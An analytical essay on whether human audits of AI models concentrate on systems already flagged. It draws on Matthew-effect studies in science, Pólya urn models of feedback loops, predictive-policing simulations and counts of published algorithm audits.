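# Cumulative Advantage in Human Review of AI Systems: Do Audits Keep Returning to Models Already Flagged?

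## The Matthew effect, and what it would mean for audits

Cumulative advantage is a process in which receiving something makes a person or thing more likely to receive more of it. Sociologists developed the idea to explain why a few scientists get most of the recognition in their fields, and in that context it is called the Matthew effect. Something similar could happen in audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, meaning assessments by people outside the team that built the system. Few people can do this work well, and someone or some rule has to decide which system they assess next.

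Suppose a reviewer has time for one more audit this year. Ten models are in wide use. An earlier audit found a fault in one of them, and nobody outside the companies has examined the other nine. The reviewer has good reasons to return to the first model, since the developer may have botched the repair and a model with one fault quite possibly has more. But any of the other nine could have a worse fault, which will go unfound if nobody looks. If most reviewers in this position return to the same model, findings about it will accumulate while the other nine remain unexamined, and readers can easily assume that those nine have no faults. Whether reviewers do return, and whether they do so because of the earlier finding, are empirical questions. The study of science offers a theory of how such a process works and some methods for detecting it.

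### Credit in science

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the effect in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." His main evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton gave this testimony some weight because the laureates themselves benefited from the pattern. He drew on Zuckerman's material so heavily that he later conceded, and repeated in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), that the original paper should have carried both their names.

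Merton concentrated on joint papers and on discoveries that two scientists make independently. In both cases the work is the same or nearly the same, so a difference in credit must have another cause. His 1988 paper gives the example of the geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby, who published two papers back to back in the same issue of a journal and swapped the order of their names. Scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the one with Hubby's first about 310 times. Lewontin was better known among the population geneticists who read the papers, and both men attributed the gap to that. The test isn't perfectly clean, since Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, and readers may have had more use for the results.

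The Matthew effect works through attention. Scientists cannot read everything in their field, so they choose what to read using cues such as the author's reputation. Merton cited a study by the American Psychological Association in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. A reader who expects an eminent author's paper to be important reads it with special care and gets more out of it as a result, which confirms the expectation. Merton treated this as a special case of the self-fulfilling prophecy. This part of his account probably applies most directly to audits, because a tester who looks harder also finds more.

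Scarcity adds to the effect. The French Academy has only forty seats, so it has always left out some people as good as its members. Merton called their position the forty-first chair. Recognition also brings resources. Centres with a record of excellence receive more research money, and their prestige attracts the most promising students. Six American universities produced 22 percent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69 percent of the PhDs who later became laureates. Merton used the phrase "cumulative advantage" for this institutional version of the effect. In 1988 he added that the gap between haves and have-nots widens only until other processes damp it.

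The historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed the idea as a mathematical rule in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). He assumed that each earlier success is equally likely to attract the next one, so a paper gains citations in proportion to those it already has. Under this rule alone, a new paper would never be cited, so Price counted publication as a first success, which gives a paper with n citations a weight of n + 1. If three papers have 0, 1 and 8 citations, their weights are 1, 2 and 9, and their chances of receiving the next citation to any of the three are 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12.

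Price then let the literature grow, with new papers entering all the time, and solved for the distribution that stays stable. The general solution is a Beta function with one free parameter. For a literature in which papers average one citation each, it reduces to

share of papers with weight n = 4 / (n(n + 1)(n + 2)).

For n = 1, the formula gives two thirds, so two in three papers have no citations. About one in 55 has nine or more. The derivation doesn't assume that any paper is better than another. If we replace citations with audits, the same formula describes a market in which models average one audit each, most have none, and a rare one has nine, although all of them are equally sound.

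Price disagreed with Merton about the second half of the verse, in which he who has not loses even what he has. He argued that much of the data fits a rule in which a citation raises the chance of another, but going without one is a "non-event" that changes nothing. The same rule seems right for audits. When reviewers pass over a model, its chance of being reviewed next shrinks only because the weights of the other models grow.

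### Telling advantage from quality

A skewed distribution alone is weak evidence of cumulative advantage, because citations would be skewed in much the same way if some scientists were much better than the rest. Testing for it requires comparing two equally good candidates, only one of whom had early success.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found such pairs in the Netherlands. The national research funder scores young researchers who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff have almost identical scores, so which side they land on is close to random. The study compares what happens to the two groups afterwards, a method called regression discontinuity. Of the applicants in the two ranks just above the cutoff, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with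 10 percent of those in the two ranks just below. Over eight years, not counting the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no significant difference in later funding, so ability is a poor explanation for the jump at the cutoff.

The money also didn't seem to make the winners more productive scientists. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or h-index (a combined measure of the two). They acknowledge that the grant may have given winners time to write a better second proposal.

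Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant (40 percent, against 59 percent of narrow winners). The losers had stopped competing, though they had not left academia or the country in greater numbers. Among those who applied, about 25 percent of narrow losers succeeded (10 out of 40), against about 44 percent of narrow winners (26 out of 59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a grant. Lower participation therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and the lower success rate among applicants accounts for the rest. However, the people who apply are not a random sample of either group, and the split could be quite different at another funder. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar effect of an early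 grant on later research income for medical research in the United Kingdom.

Prizes have a weaker effect than one might expect. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied life scientists who had received a prestigious appointment as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research foundation. They looked only at articles published before the appointment, because an honour cannot improve a paper that is already in print. They matched each article with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the Hughes appointment. The paired articles came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, listed the scientist in the same position, and had followed nearly the same citation path up to the year before the appointment. The matching produced 3,636 pairs.

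Across all pairs, the appointment brought only a slight and fading rise in citations. Articles published the year before it gained 24 extra citations over ten years, where the average control article had 68 in total, enough to move an article from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. Most older articles gained little or nothing. The effect was larger where readers had less information to judge an article by, and roughly twice as large for articles in less prestigious journals. MIT News' *How the Matthew Effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, which covers the later journal version, gives an overall gain of 12 percent. In the working paper, a 12 percent figure comes from a cruder comparison of articles written after the appointment and matched mainly on the scientist's record. When Azoulay and colleagues also matched on the journal, more than a third of that apparent effect disappeared.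 Comparisons of flagged and unflagged AI models are likely to overstate the effect of the flag in the same way, unless the models are very closely matched.

Neither study can rerun history, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) could in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, across two successive experiments, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each experiment, a fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

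In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could have almost any result. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them by number of downloads, from most to least, and inequality was greater. A public database of AI incidents that sorts models by number of entries would have much the same layout as the second experiment.

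These results support cumulative advantage as a real process, but not Price's exact rule in every case. Van de Rijt, one of the three researchers in the Dutch grant study, also led field experiments that gave early success to some people and not to others. According to Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success*, the recipients did better afterwards, but larger initial doses of success did not lead to greater success later, as Price's rule would predict they should. If audits behave like those experiments, a model's first flag would account for most of the increase in later audits, and further flags would add little.

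### From credit to audits

In auditing, audits correspond to credit, since they are scarce and reviewers give them to systems as researchers give citations to papers. A flag, meaning a recorded adverse finding, complaint or incident attached to a named system or developer, corresponds to the early prize or grant. The hypothesis is that a flag makes a system more likely to receive a further audit than an unflagged system that is equally risky, prominent and accessible.

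Unlike a reward, a flag can hurt the developer, who may lose customers, spend staff time responding and perhaps pay a fine. A developer whose model draws five audits while a rival's draws none could fairly complain of unequal treatment. But people who use the flagged model may end up with a safer product, because repeated audits find faults that the developer can then fix. The "poor" here are the users of the nine models that nobody has examined, though the developers of those models may be content. It is therefore hard to say whether concentrated auditing is bad on the whole. That depends on how many faults remain to be found in the flagged model compared with the others, and on whether the developer fixes what the audits find.

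Audits can produce the self-confirming attention that Merton described. Suppose two models have twenty faults each, and each audit finds a tenth of the faults that earlier audits missed. Either model would have two recorded faults after one audit and about eight after five. A reviewer who compares a model audited five times with one audited once sees eight faults against two and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that the first model is four times as bad. The next audit goes to the first model again, and the reviewer can now defend the choice as a response to risk.

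It is less certain that a negative mark attracts attention as a positive one does, since the studies of science deal with honours and money. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on online comments by Muchnik and colleagues, described in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. They randomly gave each of more than 100,000 comments on a website an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. Comments that started with a down-vote drew more down-votes, but also enough extra up-votes to offset them, and more ratings overall than comments left alone. Voting on a comment takes a second and an audit may take months, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

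One mechanism from the Dutch grants could have the opposite effect in audits. Unsuccessful applicants stopped applying, which widened the gap between them and the winners. Many AI developers can decide how much access to give reviewers, and a developer that has just had a bad audit has more reason to refuse the next one than a developer with a clean record. If flagged developers refused often enough, audits would shift towards systems without flags, and the process would limit itself, much as Merton expected of cumulative advantage in general.

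### Four explanations for concentrated audits

If most audits in some period cover a handful of systems, the possible reasons are earlier flags, prominence (how widely people use or discuss a system, whatever reviewers have found in it), real risk, and access. These reasons predict different things, so in principle one can tell them apart.

The ideal test of the flag's effect would copy the Dutch design. If a testing body published an adverse finding whenever a model failed more than 5 percent of its safety tests, a model that failed 5.1 percent would be flagged and one that failed 4.9 percent would not, though the two are practically the same. If further audits then went mainly to the first model, the flag would be responsible. A mistaken flag would also provide a test, because if reviewers kept returning to a model after the original finding had turned out to be wrong, risk could not be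 the reason. *Leading the Herd astray* offers a precedent with songs. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers secretly inverted the songs' true popularity, and the false popularity became real over time for most songs.

If prominence explains repeat audits, audits should follow the number of users. A popular model would attract reviewers before anyone flagged it, and an equally popular model with no flag would attract just as many. Audits also should not jump when the flag appears, so the flag's date is useful for testing this explanation. But a flag often makes news, which makes the model more prominent. Analysts therefore have to measure prominence before the flag, because controlling for its later level would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

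If real risk guides reviewers, a week of testing should yield more in a much-audited model than in one that has never been audited, judged by the number and seriousness of the new faults found. A higher yield in the much-audited model would justify going back to it, while an equal or lower yield would mean that reviewers had stayed too long. As the twenty-fault example shows, totals of known faults cannot settle this. Reviewers can only learn the yield of neglected models by auditing some of them, preferably chosen at random.

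The last of the four explanations is access. Reviewers can test a model at length if its developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sells cheap use of it through a programming interface, but they may be unable to test a rival model at all. Suppose a developer opens an unflagged model and audits follow, or shuts reviewers out of a model that is still flagged and audits stop. If nothing else changed, the difference was due to access. Access may well be the most underrated of the four, since a list of completed audits omits those that reviewers wanted to do but couldn't.

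These four reasons can work together. A widely used model with open weights might draw its first audit for those two reasons, and its second because of what the first one found. It is therefore useful to ask how much the flag adds when the other three are equal. The prize study suggests that it may add something, but not very much.

### Measuring concentration

Before anyone can explain concentration they have to measure it, and three measures between them cover most of what matters. Coverage is the share of systems in a population with at least one audit. The repeat-audit share is the share of audits that go to a system with an earlier audit behind it. The Gini coefficient, which Salganik and colleagues used for the songs, summarises how unevenly the audits fall. If x is the number of audits of a system and there are N systems, then

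G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of systems) / (2N × total number of audits).

It is the expected difference between two systems drawn at random, scaled so that 0 means complete equality and values near 1 mean one system has nearly everything.

With the ten models from the beginning and five audits to hand out, three possible allocations look like this:

| How the five audits fall | Coverage | Repeat-audit share | Gini |
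|---|---|---|---|
| All five on one model | 10% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Three on one model, one each on two others | 30% | 40% | 0.78 |
| One each on five models | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |

The middle row shows the calculation. The model with three audits differs by 2 from each of the two models with one, and by 3 from each of the seven with none, for a total of 4 + 21 = 25. The two models with one audit each differ by 1 from each of the seven with none, which adds 14. The differences total 39 when each pair is counted once, and 78 when each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing 78 by 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 gives 0.78.

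The Gini coefficient can be high when audits are scarce, even if no model is audited twice. In the last row, the reviewers have spread their work as evenly as they can, but the coefficient is still 0.50 because five audits cannot cover ten models. After a single audit, it is 0.90. The repeat-audit share also needs a baseline, since some repeats happen by chance. If each of the five audits went to a model picked at random from all ten, coverage would average 41 percent and the repeat-audit share 18 percent. Only a repeat-audit share well above 18 percent needs an explanation.

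All three measures also depend on what counts as one system. Repeats nearly disappear if each new version of a model counts as a new system, but become much more common if systems are grouped by developer. Measuring coverage also requires a sampling frame, a list of all the systems that reviewers could have audited, including those nobody has written about. Even with such a list, the figures can't establish cause. The top row of the table would look the same whether a flag kept drawing reviewers back to the same model or nine of the ten developers refused to give anyone access.

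## Predictive policing: a feedback loop worked out in numbers

Cause and effect are easier to separate when a written rule decides where inspectors go. Several police departments have used software that uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen and tells officers where to patrol. Officers who spend more time in a neighbourhood record more of the offences committed there, so the software sends them back. Because the rule is explicit, researchers can simulate this loop, and a simplified version has an exact solution.

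Police records depend on where police look. *Human in the Loop*, a doctoral dissertation (Isaac, 2018), gives the example of arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City. These rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and public marijuana use is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold in that time. The increase came after the police moved enforcement from transit stations and tourist areas towards public housing. Arrests of this kind by the city's housing police rose from none to 3,769.

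### Oakland's drug records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what forecasting software would do with records like these in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used the algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors and one of the few to publish its method. The algorithm divides a city into squares and borrows its formula from the study of earthquake aftershocks:

predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θω e^(−ωt).

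Here t is the time since each recorded crime in the square, θ sets how much one crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how fast the effect fades.

Lum and Isaac judged the forecasts against an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a national health survey with an artificial population that matched Oakland's demography, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. With the police records as input, the algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same.

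The results so far show only that the algorithm carries an old bias forward. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and added 20 percent to the crimes observed wherever it sent patrols. Those extra crimes went into the data for the following days. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted squares grew much larger than in a run without the extra crimes. The simulation shows that extra detections would feed into later forecasts, but the 20 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of how many extra detections real patrols make.

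### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem as an urn of red and black balls, with each colour standing for one area. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The set-up favours the police, since patrols are unprejudiced and find crime at each area's true rate.

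The same urn describes audits. Two AI models start with a weight of 1 each. Each review goes to a model with probability proportional to its weight, and each fault found adds 1 to that model's weight. This is Price's rule for citations, except that a review adds weight only if the reviewer finds a fault.

Suppose a review of either model has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault. The first fault found is equally likely to be in either model. If it is in the first model, the weights become 2 and 1, and the next fault found has a two-thirds chance of being there too. The probability that the first two faults are both in the first model is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both are in the second model is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one fault in each. The pattern continues, so after 100 faults every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely.

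In the long run, the first model's share of reviews is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Although the two models are equally faulty, one of them ends up with at least 75 percent of the reviews in half of histories, and with at least 90 percent in a fifth. More reviews don't even out the split, because the share settles at a value that depends largely on chance in the early draws.

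The long-run share depends heavily on the starting weights. Ensign and colleagues use a general result that this share follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting weights. Weights of 1 and 1 give the uniform distribution. With weights of 10 and 10, the share lies between about 29 and 71 percent in 95 percent of histories. The loop would skew reviewers' choices much less if they examined every model several times before letting the record guide them.

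Now let the fault rates differ slightly, at 10 percent for the first model and 9 percent for the second. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, solves such urns by asking which way the share tends to move. If x is the first model's share of the weight and a and b are the two fault rates, one review changes x on average by about

(a − b) x (1 − x) / total weight.

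With equal rates this is zero everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. If a is larger than b, it is positive for every x between 0 and 1, and the share drifts upward toward 1. A share of exactly 0 would stay there, but any share slightly above 0 drifts away from it. The first model therefore ends with nearly all the reviews with probability 1, although the second has 47 percent of the combined fault rate. The proof by Ensign and colleagues simplifies the problem by replacing the random additions with their averages. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives a theorem that covers random additions directly, and the limit is the same.

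The process approaches this limit very slowly. A theorem in Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (2007) implies that the smaller weight grows as the larger one raised to the power b/a, which is 0.9 here. In a history with average luck, the second model still has a weight of about 500 when the first reaches 1,000. The first model gets 90 percent of the reviews only when its weight is nine times the other's, which takes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, recorded faults. After 1,000 reviews, the second model would still be the more likely target in roughly two histories in five.

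For two similar models, then, early luck matters far more than runaway feedback. Lock-in comes quickly only when one model is much worse. With fault rates of 20 and 10 percent, the power is 0.5, and the first model reaches a 90 percent share after about 500 reviews, when the weights are 81 and 9. Its fair share would be 67 percent.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn on the Oakland data. The area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls and a randomly chosen area with 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first area. In simulations of 1,000 days, every patrol eventually went to the first area, whereas a split based on drug use would have sent 61 percent there. The same happened when the first area was paired with the one with the second-most incidents, where a split based on drug use would have sent 57 percent to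 the first. These urns also discarded old balls, which speeds up the process considerably.

### Correcting for where reviewers looked

A model that gets 90 percent of the reviews will produce nine times as many findings as an equally faulty model that gets 10 percent. To correct for this, each finding adds 1/p to the model's weight instead of 1, where p is the chance that the model was reviewed.

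Take 100 reviews split 90 to 10 between the models with fault rates of 10 and 9 percent:

| | Reviews | Faults found, on average | Weight of each finding | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90 | 9 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 10 |
| Second model | 10 | 0.9 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 9 |

The weights now grow in the ratio 10 to 9 however the reviews are split, and the shares settle near 53 and 47 percent. Survey statisticians use the same weighting in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample.

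Ensign and colleagues implement the idea by discarding findings at random. After a patrol finds a crime, they draw a second ball and record the crime only if the colours differ, so an area that gets 90 percent of patrols loses 90 percent of its findings. With this change, the Oakland urns settled at the correct shares. They then filtered the input to PredPol's algorithm in the same way, without altering the algorithm. Its allocations had varied wildly between simulated years without the filter, but now fluctuated around the right ratio, still with a lot of noise.

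The method is inherently noisy. If a model has a 1 percent chance of review, a single finding against it counts as 100, so one lucky discovery can greatly change the next allocation. The method can't correct for a model with no chance of review. The larger difficulty for audits is that auditors need to know p. Police software calculates it, but a researcher who picks a model because a colleague mentioned it has no such number to report.

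The feedback loop is easier to correct if reviewers also publish the reviews that found nothing. Crime data often omit patrols that saw no crime, but a tester can report 5 failures in 1,000 attempts. Whoever decides which model to review next can then compare faults per review instead of total faults, so a model no longer ranks higher just because it has been reviewed more often. This works only if the reviews are similarly thorough and every model gets at least a few.

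Assigning each review by coin toss avoids the problem. Both models get half the reviews, and the recorded faults split 53 to 47 without any weighting. If the aim is to match reviews to fault rates, the better model gets slightly too many reviews, but this does little harm. Distinguishing a 10 percent fault rate from a 9 percent one with conventional statistical confidence still takes about 13,500 reviews of each model, which suggests that reviewers would rarely know which of two such models deserved more attention.

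### Repairs, expiry and reports from users

In the urn model, finding a fault doesn't change the fault rate. Suppose instead that each model has 20 faults, the developer repairs each one when a reviewer finds it, and the flag stays on the record. Neither weight can then exceed 21, and both eventually reach it, so the reviews end up evenly split. Repair ends the feedback loop, but this can take a long time. In the worst case, reviewers find all 20 faults in the first model before any in the second. The first model then gets 21 of every 22 reviews, although it has no faults left to find. If each review of the second model has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault, reviewers will find the first one after about 220 more reviews across both models.

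Reviewers could avoid that waste by removing a flag once they had verified the repair. In this example, the weights would keep returning to 1 and 1, giving the two models equal chances of being reviewed next. But repair helps only if it lowers the number of faults left to find. If the developer's updates introduce new faults as fast as reviewers find old ones, the original loop returns.

Letting old flags expire did not remove the loop when Ensign and colleagues tried it in the Oakland urns, removing each ball with a probability of 1 percent per round. Without expiry, each new fault moves the shares less than the last because the total weight keeps growing. Expiry holds the total down, so the shares never settle. In the two-model example, the total would stay around 10, and after an average of several hundred reviews, one model would lose its last ball and never be reviewed again.

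A permanent minimum weight prevents this. If each model keeps its starting weight of 1 and only the flags expire, the first model gets about 58 percent of reviews in the long run, compared with a fair share of 53 percent. The split on a given day may be almost as uneven as before, but which model gets more reviews changes over time.

Simulations of Baltimore also give little support for using only recent crime records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. The study simulated 300 days in eight settings that differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. In all eight, maps based on one month of records distributed patrols less evenly across neighbourhoods than maps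 based on a year, as measured by the Gini coefficient. However, the gap between black and white neighbourhoods was usually larger with the one-year maps.

Findings that arrive without any review are more promising. Users may report a fault in either model, whatever the reviewers are doing. Suppose they do so at the true rates of 10 and 9 percent, and that their reports carry some fraction of the total weight, with reviewers' findings carrying the rest. The equations of Ensign and colleagues then give these long-run shares:

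| Weight given to user reports | Share of reviews going to the first model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 53% |

Even a modest flow of reports prevents complete lock-in. At equal weight, the remaining error is about one percentage point, but it is larger when the true rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, equal weighting gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols, when the correct share would be 57 percent.

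All of this assumes that users report faults at the true rates, but people do not report crime that way. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had reported ranged from 13 to 33 percent between districts. A forecasting algorithm trained only on reported crime predicted 20 percent of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate, and 126 percent in Kennedy, where more victims reported. The data included no crimes found by patrols, so a feedback loop did not cause the error. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the adjusted forecast often placed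 them in the wrong squares within the district.

For AI models, the equivalent distortion comes from prominence. If the first model has ten times as many users, it will probably draw about ten times as many reports for the same fault rate. With user reports given half the weight in the urn, the first model's share then rises from 54 to 92 percent. User reports can break the link between past and future reviews, but they may tie future reviews to popularity instead. An analyst could correct for this by dividing the reports by the number of users, if the developers disclosed that number.

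### Objections to the policing simulations

PredPol's defenders have disputed the input data. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the company says its forecasts use neither arrests nor drug offences. The Markup (2021) also noted that the Oakland study involved no predictions that PredPol had supplied to police. Lum answered the company's point in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison. She also argued that any record with uneven coverage causes the same problem, whether the unevenness comes from police or from residents.

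Her reply seems right about bias in residents' reports, which the Bogotá results support, but weaker about feedback. A feedback loop needs patrols to change the record, and a burglary that a householder phones in enters the data whether or not an officer was nearby. A system that relies less on what patrols discover should therefore have a weaker loop, as the table above shows.

Critics also objected that Lum and Isaac located drug use at users' homes, when people may take drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the incidents were for possession. More importantly, the feedback simulation does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Even a representative record would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols started adding to it.

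A more serious objection is deterrence, policing's counterpart to repair. The simulations assume that patrols find crime, but patrols are meant to prevent it. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of 20 small boxes to patrol, chosen by either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst. Which of the two was used each day was random, and the officers didn't know which it was. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analyst's, though the trial couldn't establish that the algorithm was better. The shares of arrests by race did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analyst's.

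Arrests inside the algorithm's boxes were about double those inside the analyst's. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third. This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than an analyst would, but the trial is a weak test for a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have been present on both. The trial also used burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, and the researchers warn that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts relied on arrests or on offences that police have discretion to pursue.

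Other trials had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots. The Pittsburgh officers made only 4 arrests in 20,000 patrols, which is too few discoveries to sustain much of a feedback loop.

In the Baltimore simulation, which left out deterrence, Semsar and colleagues found feedback with traditional hot-spot maps as well as with PredPol, so the problem is not specific to one company's algorithm. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and was usually the fairest over the period, although its bias grew faster. In some settings patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. A feedback loop amplifies whatever imbalance is in the initial data, and which group is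 policed more heavily depends on the city.

Real forecasts have been uneven. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by The Markup, which found that predictions were often orders of magnitude more numerous in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. The finding doesn't show how much of the unevenness came from feedback, for the same reason that a skewed count of audits doesn't prove cumulative advantage.

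### From patrols to audits

The urn's central assumption about audits is that a model's chance of review is proportional to its number of recorded faults. Nobody has measured this, and the outcome is sensitive to it. Pemantle describes urns in which the chance depends on the weight raised to some power. If the power is above 1, one model eventually gets all the reviews, even when the two are equally faulty, and it can be the model with fewer faults. Patrol maps that show only the top 20 boxes concentrate attention in a similar way. If the power is below 1, the shares of two equally faulty models even out. With a power of one half, reviews of models with fault rates of 10 and 9 percent would settle at 53 and 47 percent without any correction.

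In the field experiments on early success, larger initial doses brought no extra benefit, which gives some reason to expect a power below 1. If so, the runaway result doesn't apply to audits, though the first few flags could still skew attention for some time.

The policing researchers also chose to aim for a share of patrols in each area equal to its share of crime. It isn't obvious that audits should follow the same rule. If the fault rates really stay at 10 and 9 percent, then on average 100 reviews split 53 to 47 find about 9.5 faults, while complete lock-in on the first model finds 10. Concentration becomes wasteful when repeated reviews of one model find less and less, or when the neglected model has a rare but severe fault. The urn includes neither possibility, and it counts every fault as one ball, whether trivial or dangerous.

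Finally, developers can withhold access to their models and replace them every few months, whereas neighbourhoods stay where they are and cannot refuse a patrol. Two models that each receive a dozen reviews before being replaced will not come near the limits in the theorems, and chance will account for much of the difference between them. The loop could last longer if reviewers carry a flag over from a developer's old model to its new one, because the developer keeps its weight when the model changes.

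## Who has been audited: counts from 2012 to 2026

Several groups of researchers have collected published audits, starting with the earliest academic ones from 2012, and counted their targets. These counts show which systems reviewers have actually audited, whereas an urn model can only predict which they would audit under a given rule. In every count, a few organisations receive a large share of the audits. Almost none of the counts record which systems had already been flagged when reviewers chose them, so they are better for testing how prominence and access affect reviewers' choices than how an earlier finding does.

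### Sixty-two audits of algorithms

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 academic studies that tested publicly used algorithms for harmful behaviour such as discrimination. Bandy found the studies, published between 2012 and 2020, through a database search and other leads. They covered web search, advertising, recommendations, online prices, image recognition and software used in criminal justice.

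Google appears in 30 of the 62 audits. The total rises to 31 with Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and to 36 (58 percent) with YouTube, which Google owns. Facebook comes next with eight, and Amazon has about five.

Bandy lists the organisations in each audit, so we can count the audits that went back to an organisation researchers had examined in an earlier year. The table counts Jigsaw as part of Google but YouTube as a separate organisation.

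| Year | Audits | Naming Google | Naming an organisation audited in an earlier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| 2017 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| 2019 | 22 | 13 | 19 |
| 2020 (part of the year) | 7 | 3 | 6 |

In 2019, 19 of 22 audits (86 percent) examined an organisation already on the list. The other three examined LinkedIn, the Spanish region of Catalonia and New York City. LinkedIn's own researchers did the LinkedIn study, so it isn't an audit in the sense used here. Without it, the share is 19 of 21 (90 percent).

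Much of the jump in repeat audits from 2018 to 2019 results from how repeats are counted. Facebook, YouTube and IBM first entered the list in 2018, and any later audit of them counts as a repeat. If reviewers in 2019 had chosen the same organisations as reviewers in 2018 purely because of their size, nearly every audit would have been a repeat. The figure also depends on treating each organisation as one unit. Three of the 13 Google audits in 2019 tested image recognition, while all the earlier ones tested search, advertising, prices or maps. A reviewer who tests Google's image recognition is probably not following up a finding about its search results.

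Google's share of the audits didn't climb steadily either. It fell from 8 in 11 to about a third in 2017 and 2018, when more researchers entered the field, and then rose to 13 in 22. Runaway feedback should have produced a steadier increase, although the yearly numbers are too small to rule out a weaker effect.

The 62 audits are spread unevenly across the 34 organisations they name. Twenty of the organisations appear only once, and the Gini coefficient is about 0.54. But this figure excludes organisations that nobody audited. Adding 34 of them would raise the coefficient to 0.77, and adding 306 would raise it to 0.95. Without a sampling frame, any of these figures could be the right one.

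### Did findings bring reviewers back?

Bandy's review contains some evidence about flags, although Bandy did not set out to study them. One line of research tested whether search engines tailor results so closely that users see only views they already hold. The first audit of this kind, in 2013, found that Google personalised 11.7 percent of results on average. Later audits of Google, Facebook and Apple News mostly found little sign of such "echo chambers", but researchers kept looking for them. If adverse findings were the main reason reviewers chose a system, these results should have led them to audit other systems. The systems' prominence better explains why reviewers persisted, although some may have thought the question important enough to check again.

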